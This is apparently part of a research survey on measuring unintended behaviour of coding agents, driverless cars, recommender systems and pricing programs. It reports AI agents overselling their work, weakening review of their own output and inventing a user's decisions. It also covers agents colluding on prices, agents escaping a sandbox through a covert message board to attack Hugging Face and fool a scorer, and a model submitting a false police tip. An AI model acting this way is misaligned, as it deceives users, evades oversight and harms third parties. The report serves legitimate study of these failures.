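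Counts of how often users interrupt an agent are hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the coding agent Claude Code interrupt it in 5 percent of turns and experienced users in around 9 percent. Experienced users also let it act without approving each step in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with roughly 20 percent for new users. They probably interrupt more because they more often skip the approval step, where they could have stopped a bad action in advance, so their higher rate is not good evidence that the agent behaves worse for them.

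In 32 percent of interruptions, users wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7 percent, users had received enough help to carry on alone, and in 5 percent they had changed their minds about what they wanted.

Anthropic also had Claude classify nearly a million individual actions by its customers' agents, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure measures how often a mistake could be permanent, not how often agents made mistakes, since Anthropic's customers presumably wanted most of those emails sent. For privacy reasons, Anthropic could not check the underlying data by hand.

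Counting objections also misses flaws that developers don't notice. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the saved code. Where the agent had written more than 99 percent of it, they found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.12 where people had written everything. Some of the difference may arise because people give agents different kinds of code to write.

Many developers do not look closely at everything an agent does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 201 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. For six of the seven types of action, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than the others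 did.

### Looking for misconduct that nobody reported

For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research organisation Transluce searched 8,600 sessions for two behaviours, whether or not the user complained. The first was overselling, in which the agent makes its work seem better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the session supports. In the second, the agent weakens the review of its own work without the user's permission.

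Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay based on its author's own experience, inspired Transluce's choice of behaviours to study. The author warns that this experience is not typical, because it involves long autonomous runs on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. Transluce wanted to know how common such behaviour was in other people's sessions.

To build a language-model judge, the researchers gave Claude Fable a rough description of each behaviour and some annotated examples. It drafted detailed instructions for judging a session, and the researchers rewrote them where necessary. They tried the instructions on 100 randomly chosen sessions, spot-checked the cases labelled severe, compared the results with a small set they had labelled by hand, and revised the instructions again. Claude Opus 5 served as the final judge.

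A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or if the conduct was flagrant. For example, an agent that was supposed to interview a user received blank answers to all 16 of its questions. It invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. Under the judge's instructions, this was severe because it was flagrant, although the user noticed and little harm resulted. Another agent listed a menu link as "verified working" on a page it had no way to see, which counted as overselling but not as severe.

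Transluce also gave every severe case to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the best argument that the behaviour was absent and then decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and adjusted the instructions. This should have removed many false alarms from the severe category, but it could not find severe cases the judge had missed. Transluce did not check the milder cases this way, and it gives no precision figure comparable with Tang's 93 percent.

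The results differed greatly between SWE-chat and Transluce's own use of coding agents:

| Behaviour | SWE-chat, any severity | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce, any severity | Transluce, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Weakening review | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

How often agents weaken review depends heavily on who is using them and for what. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the severe cases, almost half of the total. Transluce thinks this may be because that user's sessions contained explicit rules for reviewing code. The overall SWE-chat rate of 1.9 percent includes many sessions that require no review, so the rate among sessions that do require it must be higher. Without that one user's cases, though, the overall rate would be closer to 1 percent.

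### Why the models cannot be compared

Transluce also published rates for each model. Claude Haiku 4.5 oversold its work in 62.2 percent of 37 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 17.4 percent of 46 sessions. The samples are small and the two models were doing different work for different people, so the gap may not reflect a difference in honesty.

Differences in session length alone can produce a large gap between models. Suppose two equally honest models each oversell in 20 percent of short sessions and 50 percent of long ones. If 80 percent of the first model's sessions are short and 80 percent of the second's are long, the first will oversell in 26 percent of its sessions and the second in 44 percent. A larger sample would make these figures more precise but would not correct for the difference in session length.

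Transluce says that a fair comparison would require giving each model the same tasks. Controlled tests of cheating do this, but researchers choose the tasks. The overall rates also reflect a particular generation of models, since almost four-fifths of the SWE-chat sessions judged for overselling used Claude Opus 4.6.

### How 78 in 100 and 2 in 100 can both be right

Tang's 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions work out at 78 per 100 sessions, while Transluce found severe cases of each behaviour in about 2 percent of SWE-chat sessions. The two studies even share some of their data. Their results are compatible because they count different things:

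| Source | What counts | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Any episode the developer objected to | 78 per 100 sessions |
| Transluce | Overselling of any severity | 34.7% of SWE-chat sessions |
| Tang and colleagues | A false report the developer objected to | About 18 per 100 sessions |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions |
| Tang and colleagues | Damage that is hard to reverse | About 0.05 per 100 sessions |

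There were an average of 78 episodes per 100 sessions, but some sessions had several, so fewer than 78 percent of sessions had any. Tang and colleagues report that a session had a 51.9 percent chance of containing an episode if the previous session in the same project did, and a 33.6 percent chance otherwise. If the overall share of sessions with an episode stays about the same from one session to the next, those figures imply that it was roughly 41 percent.

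Transluce would not count most of these episodes. For example, Tang counts a misunderstood request for page numbers if the developer complains, but such a misunderstanding is neither overselling nor a weakening of review. The closest match is between Tang's false reports and Transluce's overselling of any severity. Transluce's figure is higher, probably because its judge also counts misleading claims that the user never challenged.

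The remaining difference comes from how the studies define severity. Transluce counts flagrant conduct as severe even if it did no lasting harm, as with the invented interview answers. It therefore finds far more severe cases than Tang and colleagues, who found 11 episodes of damage that was hard to reverse. None of these numbers is the true rate of unintended behaviour. A developer deciding how much time to set aside for corrections needs the first figure in the table. The last two matter more to someone deciding whether to let an agent change a live database.

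### What practitioners report

Coding sessions are a poor guide to agents that handle insurance approvals or answer staff questions, and companies rarely publish logs from those agents. Surveys cover more kinds of work but provide less detail. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in use or on trial.

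They conclude that reliability is the main challenge. This rests partly on a survey question in which 38 percent of respondents gave top priority to "core technical performance", a category that also includes robustness and the ability to serve more users. Another 17 percent chose compliance and 3 percent chose governance. The interviews support the conclusion better, because the teams described specific problems, such as errors that multiplied as tasks became more complex. Newer models could also break workflows that depended on an older model's behaviour, so some teams kept both running.

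The teams had mostly responded by limiting what their agents could do. In the survey, 68 percent of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. One interviewed team let its agent investigate faults and write reports, but not change the live system. These limits can keep harmful incidents rare even if the model often makes mistakes.

Pan and colleagues did not measure how often the agents failed, and their sample could not support such an estimate. They recruited people through their professional networks, an online course and industry events, and left out projects that never reached a trial. Respondents could skip questions, and only 31 answered the one about how the agent's output was checked. Of the systems they described, 23 (74 percent) relied on people to check it. Pan and colleagues describe their results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how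 common each practice is.

Asking people whether they have heard of a problem is an even worse way to estimate how often it occurs. In the survey of 201 developers, 73 percent knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. A single well-publicised incident could produce that result.

### From sessions to organisations

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) announces a survey in which 53 percent of organisations reported that agents had exceeded their intended scope. Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, commissioned the survey and benefits if customers find the result alarming. Even if every answer was accurate, the figure would be a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because an organisation with one violation counts the same as one with a thousand.

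Suppose that each session has a probability p of containing a severe case, and that sessions are independent of each other. The chance that an organisation sees at least one case in n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 2 percent, close to Transluce's figure for either behaviour, the chance grows quickly:

| Sessions | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
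| 100 | 87% |

If 2 percent of sessions included a severe case and every firm ran 35 sessions, about half of the firms would be affected. Seven developers running one session a day each would reach 35 in a working week. A much lower rate could produce the same headline figure. At Tang's rate for damage that was hard to reverse, about one episode in 1,870 sessions, 53 percent of firms would be affected after roughly 1,400 sessions each. A firm with 50 developers running two sessions a day each would reach that number in 14 working days.

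But real sessions are not independent. Almost half of Transluce's severe cases of weakened review came from one person, and in Tang's data an episode in one session made another more likely in the next. Such clustering reduces the number of organisations affected. Suppose one firm in ten has severe cases in 20 percent of its sessions and the other nine have none. The average rate is still 2 percent, but after 35 sessions each, only about 10 percent of firms will have seen a case, compared with 51 percent if sessions were independent.

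The same average rate of violations can affect a tenth of firms or half of them, and a poll that finds half of them affected is consistent with many different rates. A more useful survey would ask each firm how many sessions its agents had run, how many violations it had found, and how it had looked for them. The last question matters because a firm that never checks its logs can truthfully report finding no violations.

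## Public records: driverless cars, recommender systems and pricing programs

Outsiders have measured the effects of three older kinds of learned system (driverless cars, recommender systems and pricing programs) much more thoroughly than those of most coding agents. This is because companies can keep their agents' logs private, but anyone can see a car on a public road, a post in their own feed or the price on a petrol station's sign.

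### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its software includes learned models that recognise objects and predict what other road users will do. The models stay fixed while a car drives, and Waymo updates them through software releases sent to the whole fleet. One release, dated 20 August 2025, stayed in use until Waymo began replacing it on 5 November.

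Waymo publishes a running comparison with human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. These counts follow from the differences and percentages it reports:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
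| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

The comparison includes crashes that other drivers caused. Injury crashes with pedestrians were 93 percent below the human rate, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 percent below it.

Waymo built the human baseline from police crash reports and state estimates of miles driven. It counted only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, on the types of road its cars use, which excluded freeways. It then gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32 percent that people never report to the police.

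The last adjustment is the easiest to question, because reporting habits differ between cities. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74 percent lower.

The figure for serious injuries rests on three crashes. If crashes occur independently, a count of three is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over the same distance, or a reduction of 85 to 99 percent. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category until it has obtained the police report. Three crashes left out for this reason would double the count and lower the reduction to 90 percent.

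### Objections to the comparison

Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote much of the research behind these figures, as Gizmodo's *Maybe we should pump the brakes* points out. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that the data are public and that others could do the same analysis. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, have since done their own analysis. They found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 percent below the human rate, according to Jang (2026), *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. This supports Waymo's main claim, although the reduction is smaller and the outcome measured is different.

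Nobody can make the same comparison for most of Waymo's competitors. Operators have to report their crashes to the federal government, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that they do not have to report their mileage.

Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy a standard. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that such averages include many older cars without modern safety technology. Waymo cites a study, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, that allowed for this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92 percent below those of human drivers in general and 90 percent below those of people driving recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. The study doesn't compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers, and Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate those drivers' crash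 rate.

Driverless cars also often travel empty, which reduces the number of people a crash could injure. Jang examined federal crash reports from all US operators between 2021 and 2024. Someone was injured in 28.1 percent of the driverless crashes serious enough to include, compared with 65.6 percent of comparable crashes involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 43.8 percent. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. Jang warns that trips with passengers may also differ from empty trips in route, speed and time of day.

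This confounds the injury comparison but probably does not overturn it. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as crashes with an injury.

Even a well-built baseline applies only to the conditions it covers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) stresses that crash rates per mile are comparable only if the places and operating conditions also match. Waymo's figures do not adjust for the time of day, and they cover surface streets in cities with little snow, so they do not show how the cars would compare on freeways or in a Chicago winter.

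### Three divided by n

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. Philip Koopman, who has long studied self-driving vehicle safety, makes the same point in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*: "No one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet".

A short calculation shows how much driving would be enough. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. We want the largest p for which a perfect record would still happen at least 5 percent of the time, so we set

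(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the rate could still be as high as 1 percent.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human one. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

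Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the required 275 million, but the rule of three applies only if there have been no deaths. One death, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even without a death, 275 million miles would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. Showing that their death rate was at most half the human rate would take about 550 million miles without a death. These distances also depend on the human rate, which has varied between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

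The rule also helps with Waymo's results for individual cities. Its cars had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in all three. The rates below are per million miles:

| City | Million miles | Highest rate consistent with no crashes (3/n) | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
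| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars have a lower rate of serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and the Austin record barely qualifies as strong evidence. The cars had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but they drove so short a distance there that this could have happened even if they were more dangerous than human drivers.

### School buses and the release of 20 August

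The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the n trials, but a change to the software may alter the rate.

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for such buses and then drive on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, attributes this to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The software already had a feature that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

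The feature for keeping clear of buses had apparently caused no such trouble until a change elsewhere in the software altered the predictions it used. This amounts to a distribution shift inside the car. Millions of miles driven on earlier releases could not have revealed the fault, because it did not exist before that change.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that dividing them by release would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that researchers have long pooled data on different manufacturers' versions of features such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a fair way to measure what the fleet has done so far, but it gives much weaker evidence about the software now in the cars.

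If the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, a release that lasts 11 weeks, as the August one did, covers 44 million miles. If nobody dies in those miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the release's death rate of about 6.8 per 100 million miles, roughly five or six times the human rate. No release would last long enough to establish its own record on deaths. Miles driven on earlier releases are still useful evidence, since most of the software probably carries over, but how useful depends on how much of the software the update affects. Waymo relies on separate tests before each release to decide whether new software is safe.

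Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, but no collisions. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations the agency knew of had happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

That shows that the problem persisted, but the fix may still have reduced the rate of violations. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months, and the period after the fix was about six times as long. If there were 12 violations in the first two months and 24 in the next twelve, two-thirds would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by two-thirds. Growth of the fleet would increase the later total further.

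At least one of the later violations also had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers illegally passed the same bus. Waymo considered how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall, but its report to NHTSA gives no figure, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the cars did it more often.

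### Other behaviour that crash rates miss

Waymo's cars have also driven into freeway lanes closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six such events in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May. Waymo said these happened partly because the cars failed to recognise the closures and partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the school-bus fault, too, the software put a sensible aim ahead of a more important one.

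Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software and began to return on 25 June. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. From 11 November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury, and the published comparison leaves out freeways, so they could not have affected it.

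The blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused a different kind of failure. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before proceeding. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that from about 5 pm these requests far exceeded the usual number and the answers slowed down. Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic.

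Waiting for confirmation is reasonable for one car but can fail abruptly for a fleet, and testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal this. Suppose 100 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute. They can keep up with 190 requests a minute, but at 220 the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after an hour 1,200 cars are waiting about six minutes each.

The city's account is less comforting than Waymo's. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for over two and a half hours in total, and apparently spent most of that time on hold. The agency admits that it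 can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, and that its staff were too busy to record everything.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark a blacked-out area on the cars' maps. A table of crashes per million miles would not include the delayed ambulance or the blocked buses. To track such failures, a regulator would need the number, place and duration of stops, which Waymo normally treats as confidential.

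### What Twitter's ranking showed people

A recommender system learns to predict how each user will respond to each item. In *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), Twitter, now called X, described a neural network of about 48 million parameters that it trained continuously on users' interactions. For each post, the network estimated the chance of several responses, such as a like or a reply. The system multiplied each chance by a fixed weight and added the results. Twitter's published weights were 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply.

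Suppose a friend's holiday photograph has a 20 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a reply. Counting only these two responses, it scores about 0.17. A political insult with a 5 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of a reply scores 0.43, so it ranks higher, even if most of the replies are angry. Engagement is a proxy reward for what people want to see, and it can fail in the same ways as other proxy rewards.

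To find out whether it did, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited the ranking from outside in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension. It collected about ten posts from each user's personalised feed and about ten that the user would have seen in a chronological feed of accounts they followed. Each user then answered questions about both sets, in random order, without being told which was which. Because every user rated both sets, differences between users could not explain the results.

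Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 percent of those in the chronological list. Readers said that the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but did not prefer its political posts to the chronological ones.

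The researchers also re-ranked the posts by how much users said they wanted to see them. This reduced anger and hostility but tended to favour posts that agreed with the user's politics. Stated preferences are another proxy, and a system that maximised them might leave people with less exposure to their political opponents.

The audit compares whole feeds, and the personalised one includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the engagement weights may not cause all of the difference. It also measures only what users saw and how they reacted at the time, so it can't show whether months of such posts change anyone's views.

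*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run during the 2024 US election campaign, which used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the X feeds of 1,256 people. Showing people fewer of these posts made their feelings towards the other party warmer by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more made their feelings colder by a similar amount. The effect is small, but the trial lasted only ten days.

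In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made some political opinions more conservative, but did not significantly change how people felt about the other party. This is consistent with Piccardi's result, because Piccardi changed the amount of hostile content much more selectively.

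Switching people from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect on their opinions. One likely reason is that they kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to follow, so some of its influence persisted in the chronological feed. The standard theory of performative prediction leaves out lasting effects of this kind.

### Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

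Some pricing programs follow fixed rules, such as staying one cent below the cheapest rival. Others learn from experience which prices earn the most. Economists worry that several learning programs might learn not to compete with each other, without being told to, because they all earn more that way.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested this with simulated sellers that used Q-learning, the algorithm that had learned to cooperate in Krueger's small game. Each seller saw the prices from the previous period, chose one of 15 prices, and updated its estimate of that choice's value after every sale period. The sellers could not communicate, and their only goal was their own profit. The researchers measured how far profits rose above the competitive level:

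Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A Δ of 0 means full competition, and a Δ of 1 means that the sellers earn as much as a monopolist would. In the main experiment with two sellers, the competitive profit was about 0.22 per seller and the monopoly profit about 0.34. The learners earned about 0.32, a Δ of roughly 85 percent. Δ fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

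High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete, so the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller then cut its price too, and over the next several periods both returned to roughly their old prices. This punishment usually made the original cut unprofitable. The pattern is good evidence that the programs had learned a strategy for keeping prices high, which economists call tacit collusion.

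It is less certain that this would happen in a real market. The programs took about 850,000 periods on average to stabilise, or about 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then compete with rivals trained elsewhere.

The result also depends on how the programs learn. *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what other prices would have earned. When the programs ignored future profits, the first kind could settle near the monopoly price, while the second kind reached competitive prices. Some of the high prices in such simulations may therefore come from poor exploration.

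### German petrol stations

Petrol stations in Germany have to report every price change to a public authority. Pricing software that its sellers described as using artificial intelligence became widely available there in about 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the price records to study the software's effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from the stations' pricing. A station that starts using such a program should change its prices more often and by different amounts than before, and respond faster to its rivals. They looked for sudden changes in these measures and classified a station as an adopter if several of them changed suddenly at about the same time.

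Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't. For example, a manager who buys the software might also be trying to raise profits in other ways. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption by the rest of its brand, because a decision at a brand's headquarters should affect a station's use of the software without depending on local conditions.

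In the 2020 working-paper version, adoption raised margins by an average of 9 percent at stations with local competitors and had no significant effect at stations without any. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by 28 percent if both did. The increase began only about a year after both had adopted.

Better demand prediction alone does not easily explain this pattern, because a station without competitors should then have gained too. The delay also suggests that the programs took time to learn. But the researchers could not inspect the programs, and nobody tested whether a rival would punish a forced price cut. The researchers may also have misclassified some stations, since they relied on breaks in the price records. And if a brand's headquarters introduced the software together with a new pricing strategy, the estimated effect of the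 software would include the effect of the strategy. The study is good evidence that margins rose where competing stations adopted the software at the same time, but weaker evidence that learning caused the rise.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need 850,000 periods of practice, so they avoid a strong objection to the early simulations, which was that the agents learned slowly. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents based on GPT-4 into a market like Calvano's. The agents saw recent prices and profits, and wrote notes for themselves between periods. Nobody told them to collude, but within a few hundred periods they were charging well above the competitive price.

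Agents charged more when their prompt emphasised long-run profit than when it also mentioned that undercutting rivals increases sales. The agents that charged more also expressed more concern about price wars in their notes. A shopkeeper could easily write either prompt without any thought of collusion. The unintended behaviour in this experiment came partly from an ordinary-looking instruction, and the agents' weights never changed.

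Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that such behaviour weakens when the sellers differ. Identical agents charged 22 percent above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10 percent when some agents were more patient than others, and to 7 percent when some had better data. Adding sellers also broke up the high prices, as did pairing language models with Q-learning programs. Differences in model size did not, because one seller tended to lead and the other to follow. The most worrying markets would therefore be those where most shops rent the same model on similar terms.

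Agents that can message each other don't have to rely on such signals. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes a simulated competition between vending machines in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its competitors, and they agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so the agreement served its stated goal well. An investigator could easily find this agreement in the messages, but would have only prices as evidence against the Q-learning sellers, which sent no messages.

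## Incident reports: what single failures can show

An incident report covers one event rather than the thousands summarised in crash rates and price records, but often in enough detail to help explain why an agent did something harmful. Usually several faults combine, such as an objective that rewards the wrong thing, an unwanted behaviour the model has learned, a missing check in the scaffold, and permissions broader than the agent's job requires.

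### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some tasks may have no solution.

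To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI reduced their tendency to refuse hacking requests and left out the system prompt, safety classifiers and automatic review that protect its products. It also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers get (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they could all reach a shared internal service for installing software.

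On 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks turned this service into a message board, and others then used it to reach the internet. Between 10 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face using exposed login details and previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI's technical report says that they ran commands on 41 worker processes on Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

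*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the results of an outside review by two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself and announced it on the 16th. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until the 20th.

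### What the agents were after

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. The outside reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the intended flaw. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag.

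The agents believed the scorer checked the method, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack did not raise their scores. This makes it an odd case of reward hacking, because many of the agents already had a cheat that would apparently have worked and spent days looking for another. A monitor that flagged only behaviour that raised the score would have missed the attack.

OpenAI identifies four patterns that contributed: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from each other. Of the tasks discussed on the message board during the attack, 93 percent came from the 198 that no model had solved. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others. Impossible tasks probably drove much of the behaviour, but agents also tend to work longer on hard tasks,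 which gives them more time to find a message board.

OpenAI also looked at a training run that contributed to the research model. Attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of tools became more common during the run, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI says this "may have contributed" to the attack. That caution is fair, because it had no comparable model trained without rewarding these attempts.

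The evidence about the missing safeguards is better, because OpenAI tested them. It built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and system prompt. The set-up therefore had a large effect on what the agents did, though this result doesn't explain why they tended to compromise infrastructure.

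The outside review also had limits. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and accepted OpenAI's right to redact non-public information. They were not paid, and they say their text notes every redaction that was important to their conclusions. They studied only agents that had used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so their figures can't be used to estimate how many of the others would have joined in if they had found it.

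### A false tip, a forbidden form and a deleted database

Nobody had asked the agents in the next three incidents to hack anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the cases involved US federal, state or local government websites, and Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

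Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the details of one case. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the police tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street the page named. The page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and sent the tip on 18 July.

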